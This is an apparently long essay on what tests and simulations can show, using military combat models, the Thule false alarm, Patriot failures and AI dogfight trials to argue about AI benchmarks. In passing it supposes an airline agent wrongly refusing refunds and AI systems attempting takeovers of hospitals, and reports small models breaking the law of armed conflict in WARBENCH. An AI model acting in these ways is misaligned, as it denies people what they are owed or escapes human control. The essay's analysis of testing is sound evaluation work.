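In the paper, Davis and Blumenthal use "closed" in yet another sense, to describe a simulation that the computer runs to the end without human intervention. In an interactive simulation, people make decisions along the way. But even a war game with human players at every step can leave out surprise or bad weather, and someone can still make the closed-world assumption when interpreting its result.

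### The Gulf War as a test

The 1991 war with Iraq soon provided some evidence. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with how America and its allies would defend themselves. According to Davis and Blumenthal, many of the analysts were not ready to explain what a successful attack would need, and the models were not ready to be used for that purpose.

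The military historian Shawn Woodford writes in the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) that the Defense Department's war games reportedly predicted tens of thousands of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War. All the published estimates were too high, and the department's was the worst. About 150 Americans died in battle and fewer than 500 were wounded, so even a forecast of 20,000 casualties would have been more than 30 times too high.

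The war was not a clean test of the forecasts, though, because they reportedly led commanders to make major changes to the plan that the games had simulated. A forecast of heavy losses can be wrong because the model was bad or because people acted on it in time. The error was so large that the change of plan is unlikely to explain all of it, but the casualty figures alone can't show how much each cause contributed.

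Woodford argues that the department's later models still had the same weaknesses. Some used Lanchester's equations, although several studies had found that these could not reproduce real battles. Others took the chance that a weapon hits and destroys its target, which engineers measure on proving grounds, and adjusted it by factors that came partly from expert judgement or other models, so the result was still partly a guess.

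Commenting on the article, a developer of WARSIM, an Army training simulation, pointed out that it did not use Lanchester's equations, contrary to what Woodford had written. Another commenter replied that since 2007 the Army had checked its campaign models against the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Such a check is better evidence than agreement with an older model, but it covers only one war, whose outcome the modellers already knew, so a match does not show how well the models would predict a war against a different enemy.

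### What a bad model is good for

James Hodges, another RAND researcher, thought that most combat models would never be properly validated against data, and asked what people could still do with them. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls a model bad if data contradict it, if some part of it is grossly implausible, or if it is mere conjecture. He lists these legitimate uses:

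- **Bookkeeping.** A model can organise masses of data, or give people a reason to record them carefully.
- **Running an automatic system.** Traffic engineers can control the lights on a motorway ramp with a crude model of traffic, provided the ramp works.
- **One-sided arguments.** A model that is wrong in a known direction can still support a conclusion.
- **Prompting ideas.** A surprising result can make someone go and investigate the real world.
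- **Selling an idea.** An architect's scale model shows clients what a building will look like, though nobody could live in it.
- **Training.** Some railway simulators show plain stripes at the side windows instead of telegraph poles, which would flicker and distract the trainee.

Each use of a model needs its own kind of evidence. For example, the Air Force's DRIVE program scheduled repairs using a model in which parts failed more predictably than they did in reality. The Air Force could still check whether the program worked, by counting the repaired aircraft parts that reached the right places. Hodges warns against testing such a program inside its own model, because a world that matches all of the program's assumptions is the easiest test it could face. An airline would run a similar risk if it tested a language model agent on customers simulated by the same model.

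The one-sided argument, which logicians call *a fortiori*, is the most useful one for interpreting tests. Hodges's example is JANUS, a combat simulation in which a proposed weapon always works as advertised and nothing goes wrong by accident. A colleague defended JANUS on the grounds that it limited exaggerated claims for new technology. If real combat is harder on the weapon than JANUS is, then

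chance of success in combat ≤ chance of success in JANUS

Suppose the Army would buy a weapon only if it succeeded at least half the time. If the weapon succeeds in 30% of simulated battles, it will succeed in at most 30% of real ones, and the Army can reject it. If it succeeds in 80% of simulated battles, its success rate in combat could be anywhere from zero to 80%, so the result does not justify buying it.

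The argument depends on the inequality, which has to be supported by evidence from outside the model. Hodges says that running JANUS with less favourable settings would help only if the settings were the only thing wrong with it. The argument also becomes harder to check as a model gets more complex, because each new part could make the simulation harsher than reality in some way.

Davis and Blumenthal describe a case of this. Some methods gave each type of army division a single score for its strength. Light infantry always scored badly, but in more detailed studies that accounted for terrain, it could be very good value for certain missions. Light infantry would have done better in combat than its scores suggested, so a poor score was not a reason to disband it. A simulation that counts only casualties could similarly underrate a weapon whose main effect is to frighten the enemy.

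When a test is known to be harder than reality, passing it is stronger evidence than failing it. At the US Army's National Training Center in the California desert, visiting brigades fight a resident force that imitates an enemy. That force is extremely skilled and knows the ground, because the trainers want every mistake to have consequences. Winning there is impressive, but a brigade may lose because of the resident force's unrealistic advantages, so a defeat is weak evidence about the Army's equipment or doctrine.

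Results from AISI's undefended cyber ranges can also support a conclusion in only one direction. An AI model that fails there would probably fail against defenders too, unless the range was harder than a real network in some other way.

Hodges imagines researchers who prepare blank charts, hire his 15-year-old nephew to fill in numbers, and keep the charts they can plausibly explain. He compares them to combat modellers who accept results that look reasonable and change the model when the results don't. The nephew would produce more useless charts but cost much less. In both cases the numbers only prompt an explanation, and someone still has to find evidence for it elsewhere.

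Assumptions that are reasonable individually can cause problems when combined. Modellers often add a rule that an army withdraws when the ratio of forces becomes bad enough. Hodges cites work by Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa showing that simple models with such rules can be extremely sensitive to tiny changes in some inputs. Checking each assumption separately would not have revealed this sensitivity.

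### When a model can predict

Hodges and his RAND colleague James Dewar later set out requirements for validating a model for prediction in *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992). Most of them concern the situation being modeled. It must be observable and measurable, and its structure must stay constant over time and across variations in conditions that the model leaves out. There must also be enough data to test the model's predictions.

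These conditions are met to very different degrees by an aircraft's range, a major war and an airline's refund agent:

| Condition | Aircraft's range | Major war | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable and measurable | Yes | Partly, and mostly afterwards | Yes, if the airline tracks what happens to customers |
| Constant over time | Yes, for one design | No: weapons and tactics change | Until the software, the fares or the customers change |
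| Constant when omitted conditions vary | Mostly, if the model includes payload and wind | No: morale or surprise can decide a battle | Unknown until someone varies those conditions |
| Enough data for tests | Yes | No | Yes, after a trial on real requests |

The airline is in a much better position than the general, because it can run a trial on its own requests and repeat it after every update. If it relies on the benchmark alone, it unnecessarily accepts the same limitation that military planners face.

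Some claims about AI are closer to the military case. Nobody can collect a large sample of attempts by AI systems to take over hospitals, and each new model changes the structure of the problem. A test of these claims may support, at most, a one-sided argument.

### Accreditation for a stated use

The Defense Department's main institutional answer is called verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a program does what its designers specified. Validation checks whether the model is adequate for its intended use. Accreditation is official approval to use the model for a particular purpose.

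A falling object shows the difference between the first two. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, uses the equation

Y(t) = Y(0) − ½gt²

with a starting height of 10,000 feet and g equal to 32 feet per second squared. The object should reach the ground after √(2 × 10,000/32) = 25 seconds. A program that returns 25 passes verification. The answer is about right for a heavy, streamlined bomb. But a parachutist who descends at 20 feet per second takes more than eight minutes, because the equation ignores air resistance. The same correct program is therefore valid for one use and useless for the other.

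Davis concludes that people can usually judge a model's validity only for a specific application, and that their judgement should remain provisional. He lists many kinds of evidence, including historical battles, field tests, laboratory data, exercises, expert opinion and other models. These are not equally good. For instance, agreement among experts adds little if they learned what they know from the same war games.

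In his version of accreditation, the people overseeing a study would say which conclusions the analysts may and may not draw from a model, and what further runs the analysts must present to show the uncertainty. The overseers would also consider the team's competence. An accreditation of JANUS for Hodges's purpose might allow analysts to use the model to reject weapons but not to justify a purchase.

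Davis estimates that checking a model can account for 20% of its development costs, and that serious independent verification may take six months. He writes that sponsors who will not pay for this should reduce the scope of the study or the claims they make from it. Woodford doubts that the rules have achieved much and claims that the department seldom checks its models rigorously. The Army's comparisons with the 2003 war are evidence against the strongest form of that claim, but they do not show how other services treat their models.

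### Trying many assumptions at once

Steven Bankes, also at RAND, offered a different answer in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). He distinguished consolidative from exploratory modelling. Consolidative modellers combine all the known facts into one model and use it as a substitute for the real system. Exploratory modellers don't know enough to build a reliable substitute, so they run many versions with different assumptions and look for conclusions that hold across them.

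Bigelow and Davis (2003) stress in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* that analysts should vary uncertain assumptions together and not just one at a time. Lanchester's square law shows why. Suppose an analyst assumes that 1,000 soldiers face 800 equally effective ones, but the smaller side may be 1.5 times as effective, and narrow terrain may keep a tenth of the larger side out of the battle. Under the law, the larger side still wins if only one of these is true, but loses if both are.

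| | All 1,000 can fight | Only 900 can fight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effectiveness | Larger side wins | Larger side wins |
| Smaller side 1.5 times as effective | Larger side wins | Smaller side wins |

An analyst who changed one assumption at a time would find that the larger side always wins. It loses only when both change together, because 900² = 810,000 is less than 1.5 × 800² = 960,000.

The analyst can conclude that the larger side would still win if either problem occurred alone, and that it would be worth finding out whether both could occur together. The table does not mean that the larger side has a 75% chance of winning, because nothing in the calculation makes the four combinations equally likely.

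Bigelow and Davis would let analysts describe such a model as "valid for exploratory analysis", so that nobody mistakes it for a predictive model. Exploratory modelling covers more cases but still assumes a closed world, because even a very wide exploration covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary. For example, no setting of these two assumptions would turn the square law into the linear one, or add an ambush.

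### A war game that started again

A human opponent can introduce things the modellers left out, if the organisers allow it. Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American exercise that combined live forces with computer simulation to try out new ways of fighting. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, which represented a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf.

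Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead of radio so that the Americans could not intercept them. He then attacked with missiles and small boats, and the simulation recorded the loss of 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They later restricted what Van Riper's forces could do, and he gave up his command, complaining that the exercise had become scripted.

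The organisers defended refloating the ships by saying that thousands of people were available for a limited time and had other things to try. Stopping on the day the fleet sank would have wasted most of the exercise. This is a good reason, since troops can practise a landing whether or not they would have reached the beach in a real war.

The command's own final report acknowledged that restrictions on the opposing force had ended up scripting the outcome, so the eventual American victory is not evidence that the new methods would beat an opponent free to choose its own actions. The sinking gave the Navy a plan of attack that it could examine by other means, which is the use that Hodges allows for a bad model. It did not show what would happen to a real fleet, because the result depended on how the simulation represented the ships' defences.

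### Testing a fighter against missing enemies

More recently, the US government built the Joint Simulation Environment for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft designed to operate against modern air defences. Test ranges cannot reproduce some of those defences, or enough of them at once, so in the simulation pilots in linked cockpits fly against computer-generated enemies. It was part of the aircraft's operational testing, in which military crews try out a weapon under realistic conditions. Building and accrediting the simulation took years longer than planned. The crews completed the 64 required trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024.

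Testers can check part of such a simulation by flying the real aircraft on a range and comparing the results. If the simulated radar detects a target at the same distance as the real radar, that supports the radar model under those conditions. Testers can't make this comparison for threats that the range lacks, which are the reason for building the simulation. For those threats, they rely on intelligence about foreign weapons and assume that models which work for known threats will also work for the missing ones.

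A one-sided argument would help only if the testers knew the direction of the errors. A good result is reassuring if the simulated missiles are better than the real ones, but it may be too optimistic if the intelligence services have underestimated the real missiles. Flying more missions against the same simulated missiles would not reveal that mistake.

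## Warning systems and weapons that met conditions their tests left out

Planners cannot start a war to check a simulation, but warning radars run every day and some weapons are used in combat. Several of these systems have met conditions that their designers or testers left out. Official investigations often show who made which assumptions.

### The moon over Thule

In the late 1950s, the United States began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars to detect Soviet missiles approaching over the Arctic. The first station, at Thule in Greenland, started limited operations on 30 September 1960. Five days later, the rising moon set off a level-five alarm, then the highest level, at NORAD, the air-defence headquarters in Colorado. According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, the radar detected something crossing its lower beam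 and, 20 minutes later, its upper one.

A simplified calculation shows how an object nearly a quarter of a million miles away can look like a missile. A radar measures distance by the time an echo takes to return. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, put the range of these radars at some 3,000 miles. An echo from that distance takes

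2 × 3,000 / 186,000 ≈ 0.03 seconds

while an echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. Suppose the radar sends a pulse every 0.03 seconds and its computer matches every echo to the latest pulse. The moon's echo then arrives dozens of pulses late and looks like something within 3,000 miles. Matching echoes this way is safe only if nothing farther away returns a detectable signal.

NORAD and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, both treated the alarm as false because the computer had predicted no impact points. Inferring this from the absence of predictions was reasonable, since a real attack should have produced them. The 20 minutes between the two beams was also evidence against a missile, because the system's minimum warning time was about 15 minutes and a real missile might already have landed.

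Popular accounts of the alarm are more dramatic than the official ones. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty, a figure that neither official account mentions. Others credit common sense, noting that the system was only days old and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Common sense and the missing impact points may both have played a part. But if the missing impact points decided the matter, the episode is weaker evidence that people will catch a warning system's errors when its displays look convincing.

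Engineers then stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Soon more false alarms came from vehicles near the radar reflectors and from signal generators that staff used for maintenance. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms at Thule and the second station, in Alaska, until engineers installed another modification in July 1961. Each repair dealt with a cause that had already produced false alarms.

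### What a proof of correctness leaves out

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) used the Thule alarm in *The Limits of Correctness* to question what computer scientists could promise about military software. Smith, who worked at Xerox and Stanford University, wrote the paper for a meeting of physicians who wanted to prevent nuclear war. The Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on program verification, which aims to prove programs correct.

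He argues that people who build a program first form a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world that matters to them. They use that model to write a specification, which states what the program should achieve, and the program itself, which sets out the steps. A proof of correctness shows that any computer that follows the program will satisfy the specification. The proof therefore relates two descriptions based on the same model, without checking the model against the world. If the designers at Thule had not thought of the moon, they would have left it out of the specification. The moon would then have set off the alarm even if the program had been proved correct.

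Even the specification can be wrong. Suppose a programmer specifies that a program must return two numbers whose product is a given number. For 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification, but she wanted 2 and 7. She adds that neither number may be 1, and the program returns −1 and −14.

Smith does not blame designers for leaving things out, because a model that included everything would be useless. Some traffic lights use a model that identifies cars by their metal, so a cyclist may wait at a red light indefinitely. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because designers build the simulated world from the same kind of model. Smith points out that people mostly accept programs because they have worked well for some time in their intended setting. Nobody could run such a trial of the missile-defence system President Reagan proposed, which would have needed an estimated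 ten million lines of code.

In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), Ladkin replied that Smith had overstated his case, because some abstractions are exact. Someone who counts five oranges ignores their taste, but the count is still correct. If a chip only has to do arithmetic, engineers can prove that its design meets the requirement, assuming the physical hardware works as specified. Where people operate a system, engineers can prove a conditional statement, such as that the system will do its job if the operators do theirs. Ladkin would also feel safer if the warning systems had been proven correct.

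Ladkin agrees that a proof does not guarantee that a program does what people intend, and he considers requirements the potential weak point. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, goes further and writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." A requirement such as "sound the alarm only if the Soviet Union is attacking" is harder to specify exactly than "multiply these numbers."

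### A clock that drifted at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air-defence missile system. Its designers expected the Army to use it in Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They also expected crews to move it often to avoid detection, running it for only a few hours in each place. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, and generally kept the batteries in permanent positions.

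On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The attack also wounded 97 people, and the battery never fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by congressional auditors, traced the failure to how its computer handled time.

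The computer counted tenths of a second and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that cutting off the rest made the stored value too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Every tenth of a second, the calculated time therefore fell behind by

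0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds

There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

This mattered because of the range gate. After detecting a possible Scud, the computer predicted where it would be next, and the system then ignored everything outside that area. An error in the time moved the area away from the missile. GAO calculated by how much:

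| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost its target once the gate had shifted by half its length. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20% after eight hours, which means that the limit came after about 8 × 50/20 = 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had run for five times as long. (The 687 metres implies a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far outside a gate about 275 metres long.)

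Skeel noticed a puzzle in this explanation. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. If the clock readings at both pulses are too small by one part in a million, the difference between them is too small by the same proportion. Over one second, that error would shift a Scud's predicted position by only about two millimetres.

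He found the answer in the software changes the Army made for the Gulf. Programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they had not put it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer could therefore subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the whole 0.343-second error. The error had done little harm when the software made it consistently, but the partial correction made it dangerous.

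The Army received a warning on 11 February, when the Israeli data reached the Patriot project office. Officials there thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed that other users didn't run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They had little recorded data to check this against, because US commanders had decided not to attach data recorders, fearing that these might shut the system down. The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they never used the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could safely run. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Switching a battery off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

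The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army later ran an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

More tests under the expected conditions would not have revealed the fault. If engineers had run a Patriot for four hours, switched it off and repeated this 1,000 times, they would have collected 4,000 hours of evidence, but the gate would never have shifted by more than about 10%. The tests held fixed the number of hours since the last restart, and adding more total testing time could not make up for that.

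Even if the clock had not kept the battery from firing, its missiles might have missed the Scud. The Army's project manager claimed that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) concluded that the two main documents behind this claim did not support it.

### Friendly aircraft over Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

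A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found several causes. The rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery crew's training had focused on general threats and too little on false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked wider information about which aircraft were flying where. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

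The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its own findings in 2005. It reported that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that its operators were trained to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties.

Such a change in the mix of targets is a label shift, like moving a sepsis alert to a hospital with fewer septic patients. Suppose the computer mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and detects every real missile. The table compares an invented war of the kind the method suited with the numbers from Iraq:

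| | Sorties | Enemy missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy missile attack | 4,100 | 900 | 0.41 | 0.05% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 41,000 | 9 | 4.1 | 31% |

A crew that fires at every alarm would almost always be right in the first war but wrong nearly a third of the time in the second.

The Army also asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at its research laboratory, to study the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he links the crews' "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" to training that relied on routine drills and to a design that left operators little to do but watch the screen until they suddenly had to make a decision. This explanation puts much of the responsibility on the people who designed the job. A crew that practises mainly against real threats has little chance to learn when the computer is wrong.

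The tests had included the conditions that revealed some of the problems, but the results had not led to adequate repairs. According to Hawley, the system was already known to misclassify aircraft. The Defense Science Board wrote that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the Board could not understand why nobody had fixed the problem.

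A precaution taken after the first shootdown did not prevent the second. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. On 2 April, a false missile track appeared, and a commander ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without an order to fire. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the battery, which would require changes to the software, displays and training.

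### A target recogniser with 90% confidence

An experimental US Air Force program for finding missiles in images shows the same kind of misplaced trust on a smaller scale. Major General Daniel Simpson described it in remarks that Patrick Tucker reported in *Defense One* in December 2021. Developers had trained the program to find a single surface-to-surface missile in data from one sensor, viewed at an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, in which it had to find several missiles viewed from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right perhaps 25% of the time, although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

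The 90% was therefore the program's own estimate, which nobody had tested under the new conditions. An analyst who trusted it would expect ten mistakes in 100 answers but get about 75. The insect classifier's probabilities could mislead in the same way.

The evidence is thin. Simpson gave rounded figures in a public talk and didn't say how many images were used or what counted as a correct answer. The angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result doesn't show which caused the trouble. The program was experimental, and the report does not describe anyone choosing a target with it. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and he still wanted the Air Force to develop such tools.

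### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

In DARPA's work on air combat, developers treated a simulated success as a starting point. In August 2020, the agency held a contest in which software agents from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters, armed only with guns, against one another. The winning agent, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none.

Even if the fights were independent, five wins out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 0.05^(1/5), or about 55%. All five fights were against the same pilot, who may have learned something from each defeat.

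The conditions favoured the agent. The simulator gave it exact information about its opponent's position and movement, which a pilot has to work out by eye or with imperfect sensors. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft's acceleration. The agent often flew straight at him and fired at close range. Air Force training rules forbid this tactic because the aircraft might collide, but a collision in the simulator could not hurt anyone or destroy an aircraft.

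In December 2022, DARPA and the Air Force began flying AI agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots who could take control. The agents first fought simulated opponents, and the programme's staff reported some differences from simulation. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

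In real flight, the agents had to obey the rules on safe distances and stay within the aircraft's limits. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. These changes show that the agent that won in 2020 was not ready for a real aircraft, but their number doesn't measure how wrong the simulation was, since some may have added new functions.

DARPA announced that the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who won. Even if no safety pilot had needed to take over in any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 13%. The frequent software changes weaken the evidence further, because the earlier flights tested earlier versions. The dogfights also took place under planned conditions and without live weapons, so they provide little evidence of how an agent would cope with an enemy it had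 to find for itself.

### How far the comparison with benchmarks holds

Benchmark designers, like the designers of these military tests, check a system against their own assumptions about how people will use it. An airline that tests its refund agent only on short conversations can miss later failures, much as engineers can when they run a Patriot for only four hours. If the agent starts to forget the customer's instructions after 50 messages, ten-message conversations will not reveal it, however many the airline runs.

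Benchmarks have an advantage over the combat models that RAND's analysts criticised, because evaluators run the actual AI system. If a language model books the wrong flight in a benchmark, it has made a real mistake, at least with that harness. But running the real system is not enough. Short tests of the actual software that failed at Dhahran would have given accurate results, but only about short periods of use.

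Unlike the proofs that Smith discussed, which cover every input that the specification allows, a benchmark covers only the tasks that someone ran. But running a program can reveal faults in the hardware or the harness that a proof does not cover. Neither method shows whether the people who wrote the specification or the tasks made correct assumptions about the world.

The comparison is weakest on learning from use. By the rule of three, an organisation needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000. An airline that handles 1,000 requests a day reaches this number in three days. At nine enemy missiles per war, Patriot crews would need more than 300 wars. The airline can therefore correct a wrong assumption far sooner, and its mistakes usually do much less harm.

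Faster evidence helps only if somebody records it and acts on it. The airline will not learn that its agent wrongly refused a refund if the customer gives up without complaining and nobody reviews the conversation. Even receiving evidence may not be enough, since the Army knew about the Patriot's drift two weeks before the attack. An AI company can usually update its software faster than the Army could deliver its correction to Saudi Arabia, but a faulty update can also reach every customer on the same day.

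We can't estimate from the military cases how often a test misleads people. Investigators wrote about Thule, Dhahran and the 2003 shootdowns because something went wrong, and there is no matching list of systems that worked in untested conditions. Suppose 100 systems face new conditions, ten fail, and historians write about eight of the failures and two of the successes. Someone estimating the failure rate from those histories would get 80%, when the true rate is 10%. The cases do show how a failure can happen and which assumptions are worth checking.

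### General scores and particular military uses

Armed forces now have to decide what they can infer from the benchmark scores of language models they might buy. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that general benchmarks cannot show that a model is fit for a specific military use. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

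Khlaaf and West base their argument on how engineers approve other dangerous systems. Engineers first decide what a system is for, where it will operate and how much risk is acceptable, then verify the system and validate it for that use and setting. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for approving vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West see no reason to expect results on puzzles or other generic tasks to predict performance in gathering intelligence or choosing targets.

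Khlaaf and West give safety integrity levels as an example of risk thresholds. These levels limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. Level 1 allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and level 4 in 0.001% to 0.01%. By the rule of three, supporting a limit of 10% takes about 30 trials without a failure, and supporting a limit of 0.01% takes about 30,000. A perfect score on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks supports a limit of 0.3%, which is in the range for level 2, but only for cases like those tasks.

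They also give an example of how a missing record can mislead. According to a *Washington Post* report they cite, the Israeli military estimated how many civilians an attack in Gaza might affect using data from nearby cell towers. The method did not account for people whose phones were switched off or out of power, or for children without phones. If only six in ten people carry a working phone, a count of 60 phones means about 100 people are present. Anyone who concludes that there are only 60 is making the closed-world assumption that people without a phone record are absent.

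Khlaaf and West go too far when they write that deep neural networks cannot solve tasks outside the distribution of their training data. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on new photographs but still classified many of them correctly. The system flown on the X-62A learned in simulation and could still be adapted to a real aircraft. Khlaaf and West also report no experiment comparing models' general scores with their performance in a military task, so they can't show how weak the relation is.

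Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed *WARBENCH* to include some of the missing conditions. They criticise earlier military benchmarks for assuming perfect information and powerful remote computers. They tested nine models on 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945. In some runs they removed between 20% and 80% of the tactical information or added contradictory reports. In others they used small models, or stored a model's numbers in four bits each so that it could run on weaker hardware.

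The models did much worse with missing information and with four-bit numbers. Some of the small models broke the law of armed conflict in nearly 70% of their opportunities to do so. A military buyer who had seen only results from large models with complete information would not have expected this.

WARBENCH is still a general test by Khlaaf and West's standard, because it does not examine a particular system in a particular role. The models recommend actions in written scenarios, and nobody carries them out. Since the scenarios come from history, a model might also remember what happened. Li and colleagues removed scenarios that models appeared to recall, but they could apply their more rigorous check only to open models.

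A defender of general benchmarks could reply that buyers need them for a more modest purpose, to decide which models deserve a proper trial. Khlaaf and West themselves accept that capability evaluations can be constructive if people apply systematic safety thinking to them. Suppose an army is considering 20 models, of which four are suitable for translating intercepted messages. A general language test passes 90% of the suitable models and 30% of the others:

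| | Number of models | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 4 | 3.6 |
| Unsuitable | 16 | 4.8 |
| Total | 20 | 8.4 |

The test would then be useful for screening, because the army would have to run about eight expensive trials instead of 20. But 4.8 of the 8.4 models that pass, or 57%, would be unsuitable, so an army that bought a model because of its score would probably get an unsuitable one.

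Hodges's one-sided argument supports rejecting models that fail a general test, provided the test is easier than the real job in every way that matters. A model that cannot translate clear, standard Arabic is unlikely to cope with dialect over a bad radio connection. The argument doesn't justify rejecting a model for failing at something the job does not require. A small model trained on military radio traffic might do badly on a general test that includes poetry and legal contracts, yet be the best translator of the 20.

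The 90% and 30% in this example are invented, so the army also has to find out whether its screen works. If it runs trials only on models that passed, it will never learn how many suitable ones it rejected. It could include a few randomly chosen models that failed the screen. If these did as well in the trial as those that passed, the general score would be useless for screening, and the army could drop the test.

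## Fitting the claim, the test and the deployment to one another

An army can use general scores to decide which models to try, but it eventually has to let one translate real messages. If the tests support less than a buyer wants to conclude, she can claim less, test more, limit where she uses the system, or release it gradually and watch what happens. Each option takes money or time, or loses customers. None guarantees how the system will handle cases nobody foresaw, although random checks on real use can reveal some of them.

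### Claiming only what the test supports

In January 2026, NIST published draft guidance for people who run automated benchmarks, which Kristen Smith (2026) summarises in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*. Evaluators should write down what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether each benchmark measures the thing directly or is only a proxy for it. They should also report the uncertainty and avoid claims beyond the test's intended scope. According to the draft, benchmarks work best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well for tasks that change or involve people. An airline's refund desk is an example of the second kind, because its staff deal with customers and changing fares.

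The guidance is voluntary, and NAAIMES excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about reliability, the software around the model and sandbox design, though it says many of its practices still apply to them.

Other proposals start from the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to state the claim, decide whether it concerns something the test measures directly or a broader ability, and collect the evidence that claim needs. Schwartz and colleagues similarly match methods to questions. A benchmark can show how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but researchers have to study people using AI assistants at work to find out whether the assistants improve the quality of people's work.

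Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add reliability to the guidance. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task and varied wording. Agents often coped with server errors but failed when the wording of a request changed. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability barely improved. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, but an accuracy score counts a wrong refund the same as any other failure. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and they are promoting their own reliability measures. Their most useful suggestion for buyers is that a claim should specify whether a person will check the agent's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an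 agent that acts alone.

Suppose the airline's supplier advertises that its agent "resolves 96% of customer requests". The test supports something more like this:

> In September 2026, version 3 of the agent passed 792 of 800 simple refund tasks and 168 of 200 group bookings, on one attempt each. The overall pass rate was 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of 94.8% to 97.2% for similar tasks in the same proportions. A language model played a patient customer who wrote clear English, and the agent worked on a copy of the booking database. The test included no other languages, no attempted fraud and no days with mass cancellations. The result justifies a supervised trial.

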